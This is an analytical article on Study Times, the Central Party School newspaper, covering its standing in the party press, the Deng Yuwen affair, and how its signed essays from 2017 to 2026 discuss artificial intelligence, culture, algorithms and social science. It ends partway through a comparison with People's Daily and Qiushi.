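# Study Times, the Central Party School newspaper, and its coverage of AI governance

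## The newspaper and its place in the party press

Study Times (学习时报) is the newspaper of the Central Party School in Beijing, which trains officials of the Chinese Communist Party. The school launched it on 17 September 1999, with a title handwritten by Jiang Zemin, then the party's general secretary. A subsidiary of the school now publishes it every Monday, Wednesday and Friday. It prints little breaking news and gives most of its space to essays on party theory, policy and administration. Since at least 2017, some of those essays have dealt with artificial intelligence. They are of interest because their readers include people who will have to carry out China's AI policy. How much an essay reveals about that policy depends on who wrote it, where it appeared and what came before it.

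In 2016, Study Times described itself as the party's only publicly distributed newspaper devoted to study, with intellectuals and party and government cadres (officials) at every level as its main readers. The description appeared on its website, at the top of the page for Hsiung's *传统文化是独特战略资源* (2016), an essay on traditional culture as a strategic resource. The paper circulates abroad as well as in China, so its authors know that foreigners can read them.

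Study Times was a weekly for much of its history. A 2016 page still carried the line "published on Mondays" above an essay dated a Thursday, so the paper had probably added issues by then without changing the notice.

### The school and its president

The Central Party School is at the top of a network of roughly 3,000 local party schools. Its students include provincial leaders and ministers, county party secretaries, heads of large state companies and younger officials the party is preparing for promotion. The Central Committee, the party's leading body between congresses, set out the work of all these schools in its October 2019 regulations, reproduced in 共产党员网's *中共中央印发《中国共产党党校（行政学院）工作条例》* (2019). The schools are to be the main channel for training officials and a base for the party's work on theory, and they also advise on policy. Since 2015, the central school has belonged to a pilot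 group of national think tanks.

Since 2018 the school has shared one organisation with the National Academy of Governance, which trains civil servants. That is why its current president, Cai Qi, seems to have taken office twice. Reuters' *Senior Chinese official Cai Qi tapped as head of central party school* (2026) reported that state television showed him as the new head of the party school on 5 June 2026, succeeding Chen Xi. The human resources ministry announced his appointment as head of the academy on 18 June, according to Reuters' *China appoints senior official Cai Qi as head of National Academy* (2026). By 29 August he was opening the autumn term as president, according to Xinhua's *中央党校（国家行政学院）举行秋季学期开学典礼 蔡奇出席并讲话* (2026).

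Cai is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body, and is in effect Xi Jinping's chief of staff. Xi ran the school from 2007 to 2012, and Hu Jintao ran it before becoming general secretary. The post is therefore important, but none of these reports mentions the newspaper, and it would be rash to infer a new line on AI from the change of president.

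Cai's speeches use a word, *anquan* (安全), that matters for everything the paper prints on AI. It covers both "safety" and "security", and Chinese has no everyday pair of words that separates them as English does. In July 2026 Cai asked party schools to build training around priorities such as "the coordination between development and security", in the English of Xinhua's *Senior CPC official urges Party schools to break new ground* (2026). The Chinese report of the August speech uses the same pairing, 发展和安全 (development and *anquan*). The official translation uses "security" because the phrase is an established formula about protecting the state and the economy. *Anquan* is harder to translate in an article about AI, where the author may be worried about a system that its operators cannot stop, leaked data, or hostile political content, and may move from one to another within a paragraph.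 The Chinese text may not support translating the word as "safety" throughout.

### Three publications, two ranks

People's Daily and Qiushi both belong to the Central Committee itself. Jia (2007) recounts in *二十世紀50、60年代毛澤東對《人民日報》的幾次批評* that People's Daily began in 1946 as the paper of a regional party bureau and became the Central Committee's organ in August 1949. It has the administrative rank of a ministry, and the leadership uses it to address the party and the public daily. Qiushi is the Committee's theoretical journal. Nanjing University's index of academic journals, *CSSCI 来源期刊（2019-2020）目录*, lists the Central Committee as its sponsor, whereas most journals are sponsored by a university or research institute.

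Study Times is the organ of the Central Party School, an institution under the Central Committee. The school ranks as a ministry, so its newspaper ranks a step below People's Daily. According to China Media Project (2019), a research group that follows Chinese journalism, Study Times became a central-level party news unit in 2019, bringing the number of such units back to 18. The promotion put it in the same formal class as the large national media, but it remained the organ of the school, not of the Central Committee.

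Study Times also differs in function. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes it on its translations page, *Original Source*, as a place for authoritative analysis of party directives and of theoretical and practical questions for cadres. Directives are usually written in compressed official language, and a good part of the paper consists of attempts to explain to officials such as county secretaries what the phrases mean and how to put them into practice.

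### How much one article weighs

Tsinghua University's *学习参考资料* (2019) gives a fair picture of how Party readers rank texts. The propaganda department of the university's party committee compiled the booklet in September 2019 for a political education campaign. Xi's speeches and instructions come first, followed by central documents and meetings, then editorials and "commentator articles" from People's Daily, and finally a selection of explanatory theory articles. A signed essay in Study Times would normally fall into that last group.

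The front of the booklet includes a report of a Politburo study session. At these sessions the party's top leaders, usually about two dozen people, hear an expert lecture on a chosen subject, and then the general secretary speaks. State media publish a summary, and officials treat the general secretary's remarks in it as guidance. Between 2002 and the start of 2010 the Politburo held 57 sessions, and seven scholars from the party school lectured at five of them. A session also prompts many commentaries. An essay that repeats the summary's phrases a few weeks later takes its authority from the session, and only what the author adds is new.

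An editorial states the position of the publication that prints it, which is a serious matter for a Central Committee organ. Jia describes how Mao Zedong several times attacked a single People's Daily editorial from 1956, published in a year when other leaders were trying to cut back unrealistic economic targets. Mao would probably not have attacked it so often if it had been only one journalist's opinion. A signed article mainly represents its author's position, and printing it shows only that the paper judged it fit to publish.

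How strongly a Study Times article signals policy depends heavily on its author's office. CSIS has translated a piece on finance by Qu Qingshan, whom the translators introduce as one of China's top party theorists. They note that it echoes Xi's recent emphasis on the financial system and take it as a signal of policy priorities. That reading is reasonable, given Qu's position and Xi's earlier remarks. Another piece in the same collection is by Xiang Haoyu, a research fellow at a think tank, and drawing the same conclusion from it would require much more support.

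A front-page article also generally carries more weight than one on an inside theory page, and the paper labels some of its material. Hsiung's essay ran on page A3 under the heading "special reprint" because it was an extract from a book about Xi by a scholar based in the United States. The interview series in *习近平的七年知青岁月* (Qiu, Huang and Chen 2017), about the seven years Xi spent in a village as a young man, was plainly presented as the paper's own work, with its reporters' names and an opening editor's note.

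Outsiders have often overlooked these distinctions. In March 2005 Study Times ran an article on press supervision by Ji Weimin, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and the People's Daily website reposted it. The US Congressional-Executive Commission on China concluded in *CASS Scholar* (2005) that the article's views "can fairly be said to represent the views of the Chinese Communist Party". The same note calls the article confusing, but a party with one settled view would presumably have put it more clearly. The repost shows only that a web editor thought the piece acceptable and perhaps useful. It is safer to infer only that a signed article in Study Times shows what an author may say to officials in print at a given date. A single article does not state policy, though several authors saying the same thing soon after a leader has said it is evidence of a party line.

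### The case of Deng Yuwen

The best-known episode in the paper's history concerns an article that its deputy editor, Deng Yuwen, published elsewhere. Deng's duties included checking the political correctness of articles before they were printed. In September 2012, as the party prepared to change its leadership, the business magazine *Caijing* ran his three-part essay on the record of Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao, the outgoing president and premier. Deng argued that their failures outweighed their achievements, according to The China Story's *Deng Yuwen*. The China Project's *Peak Xi Jinping* (2018) describes one part as a list of "ten grave problems" that they were leaving behind. Deng was still deputy editor the following spring.

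On 27 February 2013, soon after North Korea's third nuclear test, the *Financial Times* published Deng's "China should abandon North Korea". Deng wrote that an alliance built on ideology was dangerous, that it could pull China into a war with the United States, and that Beijing should press for Korean reunification. Because of his job, many foreign analysts took the piece as a hint from the new leadership, and some supposed the foreign ministry had cleared it.

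Deng told a South Korean researcher over lunch that the article was his own idea, according to *China-NK relations and information asymmetry* (Lee, 2016). He said several Chinese outlets had already turned it down and the ministry learned of it only when it was published. If his account is right, anyone who read the article as an official message was wrong. Deng told Lee, "I thought I knew where the boundary was," and said he had not expected China to follow his advice.

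Reports from the time say that Deng was first suspended, though the story is often told as a simple firing. *Chinese editor suspended for op-ed on North Korea ties*, a statement from the Committee to Protect Journalists dated 2 April 2013, cites his interview with the South Korean newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*, in which he said that the foreign ministry had objected strongly and that he was suspended indefinitely with pay. The statement also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that the suspension was for one month. Deng declined to confirm the suspension when Zhou reached him by telephone for *Journalist suspended over FT article asking China to abandon North Korea*. Lee, writing three years later, says that the ministry complained to Deng's employer and that he lost the job "soon afterwards". The suspension therefore dates from about the start of April 2013, and the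 dismissal came later, on a date these accounts don't give.

Chinese internet users discussed the case widely. China Media Project (2013) translated one comment that read, "The system can't even stomach its own people." Deng's essay had not gone through a party editor, so foreign readers could infer very little about its standing from his title. An article in Study Times, by contrast, has at least passed the kind of check that Deng used to perform.

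The case is weaker evidence about what the paper itself published, since it concerned what a staff member wrote elsewhere. Study Times once had a reputation for boldness, and there are other signs that the room for it shrank. In a December 2015 speech, *习近平在全国党校工作会议上的讲话*, Xi told party schools that they must "bear the party's surname", meaning that loyalty to the party comes before anything else they do. He added that there could be no vagueness or wavering on leading principles. Because Study Times belongs to a party school, it could not easily ignore these instructions.

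Deng later made a harsher charge. In June 2020, in the Chinese-language *World Journal*, he accused his old paper of sinking without limit and promoting a cult of Xi. As a former insider he knew the newsroom well, but he also had a grievance. Part of the charge is easy to check. The series on Xi's village years exists, and a follow-up in August 2017 called it a precious spiritual treasure and made the leader's early life a study task for a city's officials. Neither piece shows how much such writing grew after 2013, or whether debate on less sensitive subjects narrowed as much. The paper may well have allowed more disagreement about technology policy than about Xi's biography, but confirming that would require reading the articles themselves.

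### The evidence available

The paper's online edition is the best source for these articles because it gives the date, page, author and length of each. Party websites and universities repost many of them, usually with the source and author but often without the page, and sometimes under the date of the repost. For example, the follow-up on Xi's village years appeared on 25 August 2017, but the university compilation that includes it is dated 29 August. CSIS and others have translated a small number of articles into English, and news reports quote a few more.

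All of these except the online edition are selections made for a purpose. A university reposts what its staff are supposed to study, and a Washington think tank translates what bears on American policy. An article on AI and foreign rivalry is therefore more likely to reach an English reader than one on AI in county government offices, whichever the paper prints more often. Nobody appears to have published a count of the paper's AI articles, by year or by theme. Without one, a claim that Study Times writes more about AI risk than it used to can rest only on individual named and dated articles. If the record has no articles for a given year, that may only mean that nobody reposted what the paper ran.

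## Articles on AI from 2017 to 2024

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Under the plan, China was to match the leading countries in AI by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. After that, Study Times contributors had little room to question whether China should develop AI, though they could still debate how to do it.

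The plan also called for research into AI's legal, ethical and social problems, and for laws and an ethical framework to keep its development healthy. Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2021) quote that passage at the start of *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策*, a survey of AI ethics. The third author, Tan Tieniu, works on computer vision at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and had already raised the subject with China's lawmakers.

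### What officials heard before ChatGPT

In 2018 Tan lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. His text shows that Chinese officials were hearing about AI's dangers years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In the lecture, translated as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan 2018), he called AI a double-edged sword and divided opinion about it into an "angel camp" and a "devil camp". He told the legislators that the devil camp thought AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He also described a report that Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and others had published that February on how malicious uses of AI could threaten digital, physical and political security.

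Tan himself then warned that AI might bring a loss of control over security, make the law less precise, weaken moral standards, upset the ethical order and expose private information. The first risk looks like what is now usually called loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways people can no longer direct or stop, but it may be broader. "Security" probably translates *anquan*, and Tan could just as easily have meant public order or data security. He added that speculators were exploiting the fashion for AI and might create a bubble. He thought general AI, meaning a system with the range of a human mind, was still at its starting stage.

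Little of this made him want to slow down. He described the major developed countries as competing for dominance in the technology and wanted China to carry out its plan. Many later Chinese texts on AI also combine a warning with a call to speed up, so that combination alone is not a sign of a new line.

At a 2019 meeting with Politburo members, Xi Jinping called for the use of AI in every stage of news work, from collecting stories to gathering readers' reactions, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing must harness AI to boost China’s image on the ‘global stage’*. He also called on officials to "harness algorithms with [the party's] mainstream values" and to become better at guiding public opinion.

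"Mainstream" in this phrase refers to the values the party endorses, regardless of what most people think. The algorithms that mattered most to the media in 2019 were recommendation systems, the software that chooses which stories and videos a user sees next. A system built only to hold attention will promote anything that does so, including material that officials would rather people not see. Xi was asking for the party's preferences to count in that choice. Generative AI widens the demand considerably, since the software now writes the text as well as choosing who sees it. Zhao Weidong returned to algorithms in a later Study Times article.

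### An expert on military AI

A limited search found no dated Study Times article on AI from 2017 to 2022.

One undated Study Times article discusses military AI. China Policy, a research firm that summarises Chinese policy writing in English, covers it briefly in *military AI key to future wars*. An expert told Study Times that rapid advances in intelligent technology, and its wide use by armed forces, would profoundly change the theory of war, how armies fight and how they are organised. The expert urged China to seize the opportunity.

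China Policy's summary does not name the expert. Just before this passage, it cites Shi Haiming, an associate professor at the National University of Defense Technology, who expects AI to dominate the effort to make the military "smart" and to upgrade the whole military chain. The expert may be Shi, but China Policy does not say so, and Shi's remarks may come from another publication.

The article may date from the years just after the 2017 plan, but its argument would have fitted equally well in 2023. Whatever its date, it shows that the paper's coverage of AI has extended beyond propaganda and ideology.

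### Li Chunyan on ChatGPT and foreign opinion

Study Times published an article by Li Chunyan on AI-generated content and international communication, probably in January 2024. Jane Cai reported from Beijing for the South China Morning Post that it came out on a Friday, but the date cannot be confirmed from her report.

Li writes that AI-generated content is gaining influence over public opinion and predicts that this will bring "profound changes to the landscape of international communication". Li believes that foreign media are already good at using AI to lead international discussion and that China should be more vigilant towards them. Li therefore argues that understanding and using the technology behind ChatGPT matters to China's overall strength and to its "discourse right on the global stage", in the South China Morning Post's translation.

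"Discourse right" is a literal translation of a party term more often translated as "discourse power." It means the ability to shape how issues are discussed, especially abroad, by influencing which subjects come up, what words people use, and whose account they start from. Party writers commonly hold that Western countries have too much of this power and China too little. If so, a new way of producing and spreading text is both a threat and an opportunity for China, which is how Li treats it.

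Li's advice is mostly practical. Li says Chinese media should learn to use the tools, identify their foreign audiences more precisely and improve their messages. Applications like ChatGPT, Li writes, can help China "tell China stories well", a slogan Xi had used for years, as well as recognise ideological issues and guide particular discussions abroad. Recognising ideological issues suggests using AI to sort and flag what other people write, not only to produce text. Guiding discussions abroad extends to foreigners the party's established practice of guiding public opinion at home, though foreigners have many other sources to read.

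Li also wants editors to make up for "AI-generated content value defects." The English is awkward and could mean that generated text lacks values or that it carries the wrong ones. Either way, Li does not regard a chatbot's output as neutral material that an editor can simply print. Xi's position in 2019 was similar, though it concerned the ranking of articles rather than their contents.

The remedies do not quite match the problem. If a reader in Brazil asks ChatGPT about China, the answer comes from an American company's model, and no Chinese editor sees it first. Better targeting and more careful editing would improve what Chinese outlets publish but would hardly change that answer. To change it, China would need to get foreign readers to use Chinese models or influence the American models' training data. In Cai's account, Li proposes neither. The article seems to treat AI mainly as a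 tool for newsrooms, though it opens with a broader forecast.

It is hard to judge how much official weight the article has. The headline of Cai's report attributes the argument to the "party newspaper", but the article is signed, and the report does not mention Li's job. Li's main ideas did have high-level backing, because Xi had already asked the media to adopt AI and to steer it with the party's values. Li added an emphasis on generated text and on audiences abroad.

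### Did Li want less censorship?

According to the South China Morning Post report, Li asked propaganda officials to be "more cautious about censoring the AI-generated content" and wanted editors and reporters to scrutinize content more closely. On a quick reading, these requests seem to conflict, because the first sounds like a call for less control and the second for more.

Li may have meant both, with officials less quick to block AI-generated material and newsrooms checking their own work more closely before publishing it. There would be a good reason to ask for this, since a chatbot that does not answer political questions is little help in a political argument with foreigners. When the newspaper put political questions to several Chinese chatbots, they avoided the questions or sent them for a security review. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so newsrooms that took Li's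 advice would largely have had to use these domestic systems.

The other reading is that "more cautious about censoring" is a clumsy way of saying that officials should censor more thoroughly. Chinese editors use the word *shenhe* (审核) both for checking copy in general and for political vetting, and English writers often translate it as "censor". If Li used that word, a phrase meaning "more careful review" could easily have ended up meaning nearly the opposite in English.

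The second reading is more likely, though only Li's Chinese text could settle the matter. The line about caution is the reporter's paraphrase, whereas the call for scrutiny comes with a quotation from Li, who wants it "to compensate for the shortcomings of AI-generated content value defects". Someone worried about defective values would not usually recommend looser control. In Arcesati and Creemers, *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, describes how the obligations on Chinese generative AI companies were becoming detailed technical standards, partly to stop chatbots from producing politically undesirable information. An appeal for looser control in a party-school newspaper would have gone against that trend and been the most newsworthy thing in the article, yet the summary points under the report's headline mention only stronger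 scrutiny.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Only these two articles are available for comparing the newspaper's own coverage before and after ChatGPT, and one is undated, so neither certainly predates ChatGPT. They also cover different subjects. The military expert wants China to seize an opportunity in war, while Li wants it to seize one in communication and guard against foreign media and faulty content. The choice of topic could entirely explain this contrast, so it is not evidence that the newspaper's tone changed.

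It makes more sense to compare Li's views with what officials had already heard from other sources. Tan's 2018 list was broader than anything Cai reports from Li, and included law, ethics and privacy. Li concentrates on opinion and ideology, which are closer to the party's oldest worries about the media. Rogier Creemers, who teaches modern Chinese studies at Leiden University, writes that influence over public opinion has concerned the leadership since at least 1989, and that this concern changes form with each new technology. On that account, Li was applying an existing concern to ChatGPT.

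Other Chinese authors were more alarmed. Arcesati and Creemers discuss an article on ChatGPT and national security by two academics, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, in the *Journal of International Security Studies*. Huang and Yao see leadership in AI as a way for the United States to preserve its dominance, and they expect the world to divide into AI "haves and have-nots". They worry that Western countries will use the technology to manipulate opinion against China, and that ChatGPT's demand for data will endanger government secrets. They also worry about crime and mass unemployment. Arcesati notes that such pessimism had become more common in China after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips.

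Li shares the concern about opinion but is more confident about the solution. Huang and Yao want China to set up regional organisations that would share models and training data with other countries and help them build infrastructure, which would at least address whose chatbot people abroad use. Li's programme only requires Chinese newsrooms to learn new tools and check the results. The proposals may differ partly because Huang and Yao were writing about the balance of power for other specialists, while Study Times is written for officials, who need advice they can act on in their own departments.

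Creemers also points out that Chinese experts close to the state tend to write about any new technology in much the same way. They explain its features, weigh its benefits against its risks and finish with advice to the authorities. Li's article follows this pattern, as does Tan's lecture from more than four years earlier, so the mixture of enthusiasm and warning in Li's article cannot be attributed to ChatGPT. A real change in Study Times would have to appear in the specific risks its authors name and the measures they call for. Finding it would require several dated articles from before late 2022 and several from after.

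## Articles on AI in 2025 and 2026

Two later Study Times articles have firm dates, and both ran on the front page. Zhao Weidong, the deputy head in charge of daily work at Beijing's propaganda department, wrote about AI and culture on 28 November 2025. Zhang Donggang, the party secretary of Renmin University of China, wrote about AI and the social sciences on 25 May 2026. A Chinese university's party secretary generally outranks its president. Zhao and Zhang both manage people who write, broadcast or teach, but neither belongs to the central leadership.

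### Zhao Weidong on the cost of being slow

Zhao's *Seizing the Strategic Initiative in Utilizing Information Technology to Advance Cultural Construction* (2025) starts from the Central Committee's October 2025 meeting. The meeting reaffirmed the goal of making China a "cultural powerhouse" by 2035 and, according to Zhao, gave information technology an unprecedented place in the plan.

Zhao traces the history of culture from "lead and fire", meaning hot-metal type, through "light and electricity" to data and the internet. Each step changed how people made culture and how it reached an audience. Generative AI is now changing both again, and Zhao thinks the opportunity will be brief. Zhao regards even slow progress as going backwards, and warns that if China adapts too slowly, its culture may "have its foundations shaken, lose its audience, and miss opportunities for development".

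All these losses come from using AI too little or too late. Zhao's other main worry is foreign competition. Zhao argues that Western culture is spreading around the world through the West's lead in information technology, and that this poses "a real threat to our country's cultural security". Here *anquan* clearly means "security", because the danger is a rival culture. Li Chunyan had made a similar argument about foreign media. Zhao extends it from newsrooms to all of culture, including the culture industry, and, much like Li, recommends adopting the technology faster.

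Zhao turns to limits only after this, writing that adopting AI "has direction, stance, and principles" and does not mean "governing by doing nothing", an old Daoist ideal of rule. In Zhao's view, the party must keep its leadership over culture, and officials should get as much benefit as possible from information technology while preventing its harms.

*Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems* (Grey, 2025), a short piece for a South African opinion site, quotes Zhao's sentence on algorithms in English. In this version, Zhao calls on the authorities to "strengthen value guidance over algorithms" and to stop applications of technology from "deviating from the correct orientation". They should also ensure that these applications spread core socialist values, promote "positive energy" and cultivate "noble aesthetic tastes among the people".

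The core socialist values are an official list of twelve, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. "Positive energy" is the party's term for uplifting material that reflects well on society and its leaders. The mention of taste extends the demand well beyond politics, since a stream of crude comedy could fail Zhao's test without mentioning the government.

Officials had held this view of taste for some time. In 2021 the party's Central Propaganda Department, the culture ministry, the broadcasting regulator and other bodies issued guidelines on arts criticism. Qu reported in the South China Morning Post that the agencies wanted to improve such criticism partly by limiting the role of algorithms in distributing content.

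Grey goes much further than Zhao. He predicts that credit scores, job searches and education tools will reward ideological conformity and quietly punish dissent. The sentence he quotes is about what people see and hear, and it mentions none of these. It fits recommendation feeds, which Grey also lists, far better than it fits lending or hiring.

### What value guidance asks of platforms and regulators

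Recommendation systems typically rank items by how likely a user is to watch, like or share them. Value guidance requires platforms to consider other factors too, such as who published an item.

Wang Gaofei, chief executive of the social media platform Weibo, described how it does this at an event in Nanning on 30 March 2025. The internet regulator's governance bureau organised the event, which was about "mainstream values" and algorithms. Guangming Online, a state news site that co-hosted it with the video app Douyin, reported his remarks in *今天，我们需要什么样的互联网算法* ("What kind of internet algorithms do we need today?", 2025). Weibo lets media organisations label their posts, with options including "rumour rebuttal", "themed propaganda" and "official response", and gives original content extra weight in its recommendations according to those labels. Since 2024 it has also helped more "positive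 energy" topics on to its list of trending searches and sent them more traffic.

Wang offered figures to show that this was working. The number of top-ten trending topics hosted by media organisations rose 90 per cent in the second half of 2024 from the preceding period. Over the whole year, 96 per cent of trending topics on current affairs came from the media. Because Weibo was boosting such topics at the time, the figures are evidence that the platform changed what it displayed, but not that users preferred the result or believed it. This limitation matters to anyone who, like Zhao, is worried about losing the audience.

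The speakers in Nanning were responding to several complaints about algorithms. One was the "information cocoon", in which users see only more of what they have already chosen. Another was price discrimination, in which a shopping or travel app charges regular customers more because its operator knows they will pay. Wan Xinrong (2024), an associate professor of Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University, adds manipulation of public opinion, addiction, bias and the spread of entertainment into everything. Wan traces information through data collection, production, personalised distribution and the feedback that shapes the next round, and argues that algorithms weaken the official line along the way.

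Value guidance suits some of these problems much better than others. Promoting approved news gives people more stories in common, which could weaken information cocoons, although it replaces them with a selection the party prefers. It does not help a customer who has paid too much for a hotel room. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover the two matters in separate articles. One requires platforms to display content that fits mainstream values prominently, such as on home screens and trending lists, and the other forbids unreasonable differences in price. Measures issued in 2023 on generative AI extended the duty to uphold core socialist values to AI-generated text and images.

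The title of Wan's essay, *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径*, uses Xi Jinping's 2019 phrase about harnessing algorithms with mainstream values. Wan openly describes this as a way of governing through power, specifically leadership, management and discourse power. Besides orders, Wan's remedies include teaching people how algorithms affect them and strengthening the industry's own ethics.

*算法治理的整合型沟通架构*, an article in Beihang University's social science journal, sets out a division of labour under party leadership in which central bodies coordinate, regulators supervise their industries, technical standards support the rules, and platforms carry them out. The article describes this as a move from regulating algorithms from outside to building political aims into the system. This description fits Weibo's labels, which let a newsroom alter a ranking without asking a regulator to intervene.

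### The Politburo session of the same day

Zhao's article appeared in the newspaper dated 28 November. The Politburo held its study session on the internet that afternoon, and Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party Central* (2025) is dated 29 November. Grey wrote that the article appeared shortly after the session, but Zhao cannot have been explaining a speech that Xi had not yet given. Editors may have known that the session was coming and chosen the date to match, though Zhao cites the October meeting as the article's authority.

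A session in April 2025 dealt with AI itself. The November session was on "online ecosystem governance", the party's term for managing what circulates on the internet and who profits from it. Shi Jianzhong, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, gave the lecture, and Xi then spoke. He wanted officials to guide platforms, individual account holders and the agencies that manage online personalities to become "spreaders of positive energy". He also called for a crackdown on "online chaos", including the business interests behind it.

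Xi's methods included education, legislation, policy guidance and administrative permits. The permits are important because a company that needs one to operate has a strong reason to follow guidance that no court would enforce.

In the summary, Xi said that AI and big data brought new challenges for governing the internet but also "supporting conditions". He encouraged the development and practical use of new technology, combined with graded regulation and stronger protection for networks and data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the summary, concluded that Xi seemed to see AI as more of a help than a threat to the party's control of the Chinese internet. The passage on AI supports that reading, though it is only a few sentences of the summary.

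According to Grey, the Politburo discussed how AI could monitor public opinion, flag undesirable trends and let the state stop dissent from growing. Grey gives no source for this, and the official summary doesn't mention it. Xi did ask officials to get better at using the internet to understand "the will of the people", and AI may well be useful for that, but the summary doesn't connect the two. Politburo members could have discussed it in private.

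Zhao and Xi agree closely on what platforms should promote, even though Zhao's article came first. Both were probably drawing on language the party had used for years.

### Zhang Donggang on AI and Chinese social science

Zhang writes about the "autonomous knowledge system", the party's project of building social science on Chinese concepts instead of imported ones. Xi made the project prominent in April 2022, when he said on a visit to Renmin University that developing philosophy and social science with Chinese characteristics ultimately meant building such a system. Tao Wenzhao (2025), a professor at the same university, shows in *构建马克思主义学科自主知识体系的着力点* how quickly academics responded. Before 2022, the main Chinese database of academic papers had fewer than ten papers a year with the phrase in their titles. It had 65 in 2022, 304 in 2023 and 470 in 2024.

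Zhang wrote in May 2026, an obvious occasion because it was the tenth anniversary of Xi's speech of 17 May 2016 on philosophy and the social sciences, and Xi had issued a new instruction on the subject. *学科动态* (2026), a bulletin from Capital University of Economics and Business, collected official texts, commentary and reports from universities for the anniversary. Much of the article's authority therefore comes from a campaign about scholarship, to which Zhang added the topic of AI.

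In *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2026) writes that AI gives new energy to building this system, while philosophy and the social sciences in turn guide AI so that it serves China's modernisation. Zhang uses Marxist reasoning, treating AI as a form of "general intellect", Marx's term for a society's shared knowledge once it has become a force of production. Since Marxists expect ideas and institutions to change when the forces of production do, Zhang concludes that the social sciences will have to change too.

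Scholars can no longer study only human behaviour in physical space. They must also examine how people interact with machines, how algorithms direct behaviour and what traces both leave in data. The way they gain knowledge also changes, because patterns can "emerge" from very large datasets before anyone has a theory to explain them. Zhang says this challenges the traditional belief that there can be no knowledge without theory. Scholars also gain new methods, such as using generative AI to simulate a society.

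Zhang then compares traditional scholarship to a "handicraft workshop", in which one person reads, does fieldwork and writes a book over a long period, mostly for other scholars. AI can search the literature, suggest questions, translate and summarise the results, and deliver them to the right readers. Zhang includes the monitoring of public opinion among the sources of new questions, so Study Times does mention AI in connection with opinion monitoring, but as a way of finding research topics.

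The proposals on academic evaluation would affect universities most directly. Zhang calls evaluation a conductor's "baton" because it sets the standard for researchers' work. Algorithms could check whether a paper follows academic norms and assess its originality and influence. They could also track research as it proceeds and build an "academic growth file" on each scholar. Zhang hopes this would end the habit of judging an article by the journal that printed it, or a career by the number of publications.

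A score depends on its criteria, and Zhang's include originality, social influence, international visibility and the power to transmit culture. Whoever sets the weights of these criteria will influence what scholars choose to write, just as Weibo's weights influence what its users see.

Zhang names three dangers. Researchers who depend on algorithms may lose their "subjectivity", meaning their capacity to think and choose for themselves. Misuse of generated text may weaken originality. Some institutions can obtain and use the technology more easily than others, which may widen the gap between rich and poor in academic resources. Zhang calls this last danger the "Matthew effect", after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that those who have will receive more.

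The warning about dependence is in tension with the benefits that come before it. A scholar who takes topics from a trend analysis, reads model-written abstracts and revises to satisfy an automated assessor has already delegated much of their judgement. If many scholars use the same tools, they may also end up asking the same questions. Zhang answers that AI must serve the project's central goal and that its use should proceed "steadily, securely and under control". Zhang sets priorities here but does not specify how much of the work a researcher should refuse to delegate.

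Zhang also sets three standards for the knowledge system. It must be systematic, because scattered findings don't add up to a theory. It needs scholarly grounding, or it will be "a hollow shell". And it needs "signature concepts", recognisable Chinese terms that can gain influence at home and abroad. A model trained mainly on foreign scholarship will probably explain China in foreign terms, so anyone who takes the project seriously would want more Chinese sources in the training data and Chinese scholars judging the output.

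### The risks they name

Zhao warns about cultural decline, Western influence and technology that departs from the party's values. Zhang warns about weaker scholars, unoriginal work and unequal access. In both cases the harm comes from how people use AI, or from their failure to use it. Neither warns about AI systems that their operators cannot stop, mass unemployment, or AI that helps criminals and terrorists. Zhang's phrase "under control" refers to keeping AI's role in scholarship in line with the project, not to operators' ability to stop a system.

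Chinese officials could discuss these risks publicly. In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee and its national computer emergency centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which lists loss of control as a risk and includes preventing it among its principles.

The authors' jobs probably explain much of the difference. A propaganda official would be expected to write about culture and the head of a university about scholarship, whatever their views on losing control of AI. Both articles are available in English because Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, chose to translate them. Study Times publishes roughly 150 issues a year, so two articles are far too few to show that it has not covered loss of control, an AI law, ethics review, jobs, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek or officials' own use of chatbots.

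## How People's Daily and Qiushi cover the same events

Zhao Weidong and Zhang Donggang wrote about culture and scholarship, so a fairer test of Study Times would compare it with People's Daily and Qiushi on the same event. Three events are obvious candidates: the Central Committee's Third Plenum in July 2024, the Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, and Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. People's Daily published several articles around the study session and the speech. A limited search found no article in Study Times or Qiushi explaining any of the three events, so the comparison with those two publications is still unresolved. The best available evidence is from differences within People's Daily.

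### The official texts

The Third Plenum was about reform in general, from the economy to the armed forces. The Central Committee's Decision fills 37 pages of a booklet that Beijing Institute of Technology (2024) compiled for its teachers that August, and one clause deals with the oversight of AI safety. Two specialists writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of short comments from a Stanford University project, translate it as a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety". Li Shenglong's *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics* (2025) quotes the same clause, which Li's translator renders as "establish an AI security regulation system". The Chinese word, *anquan*, can mean either "safety" or "security". The clause comes straight after a call for stronger network security institutions, which favours "security", but the Central Committee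 did not say which dangers it meant. Besides newspapers, officials who wanted the Decision explained could turn to Study Press' *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a guide from two party publishing houses.

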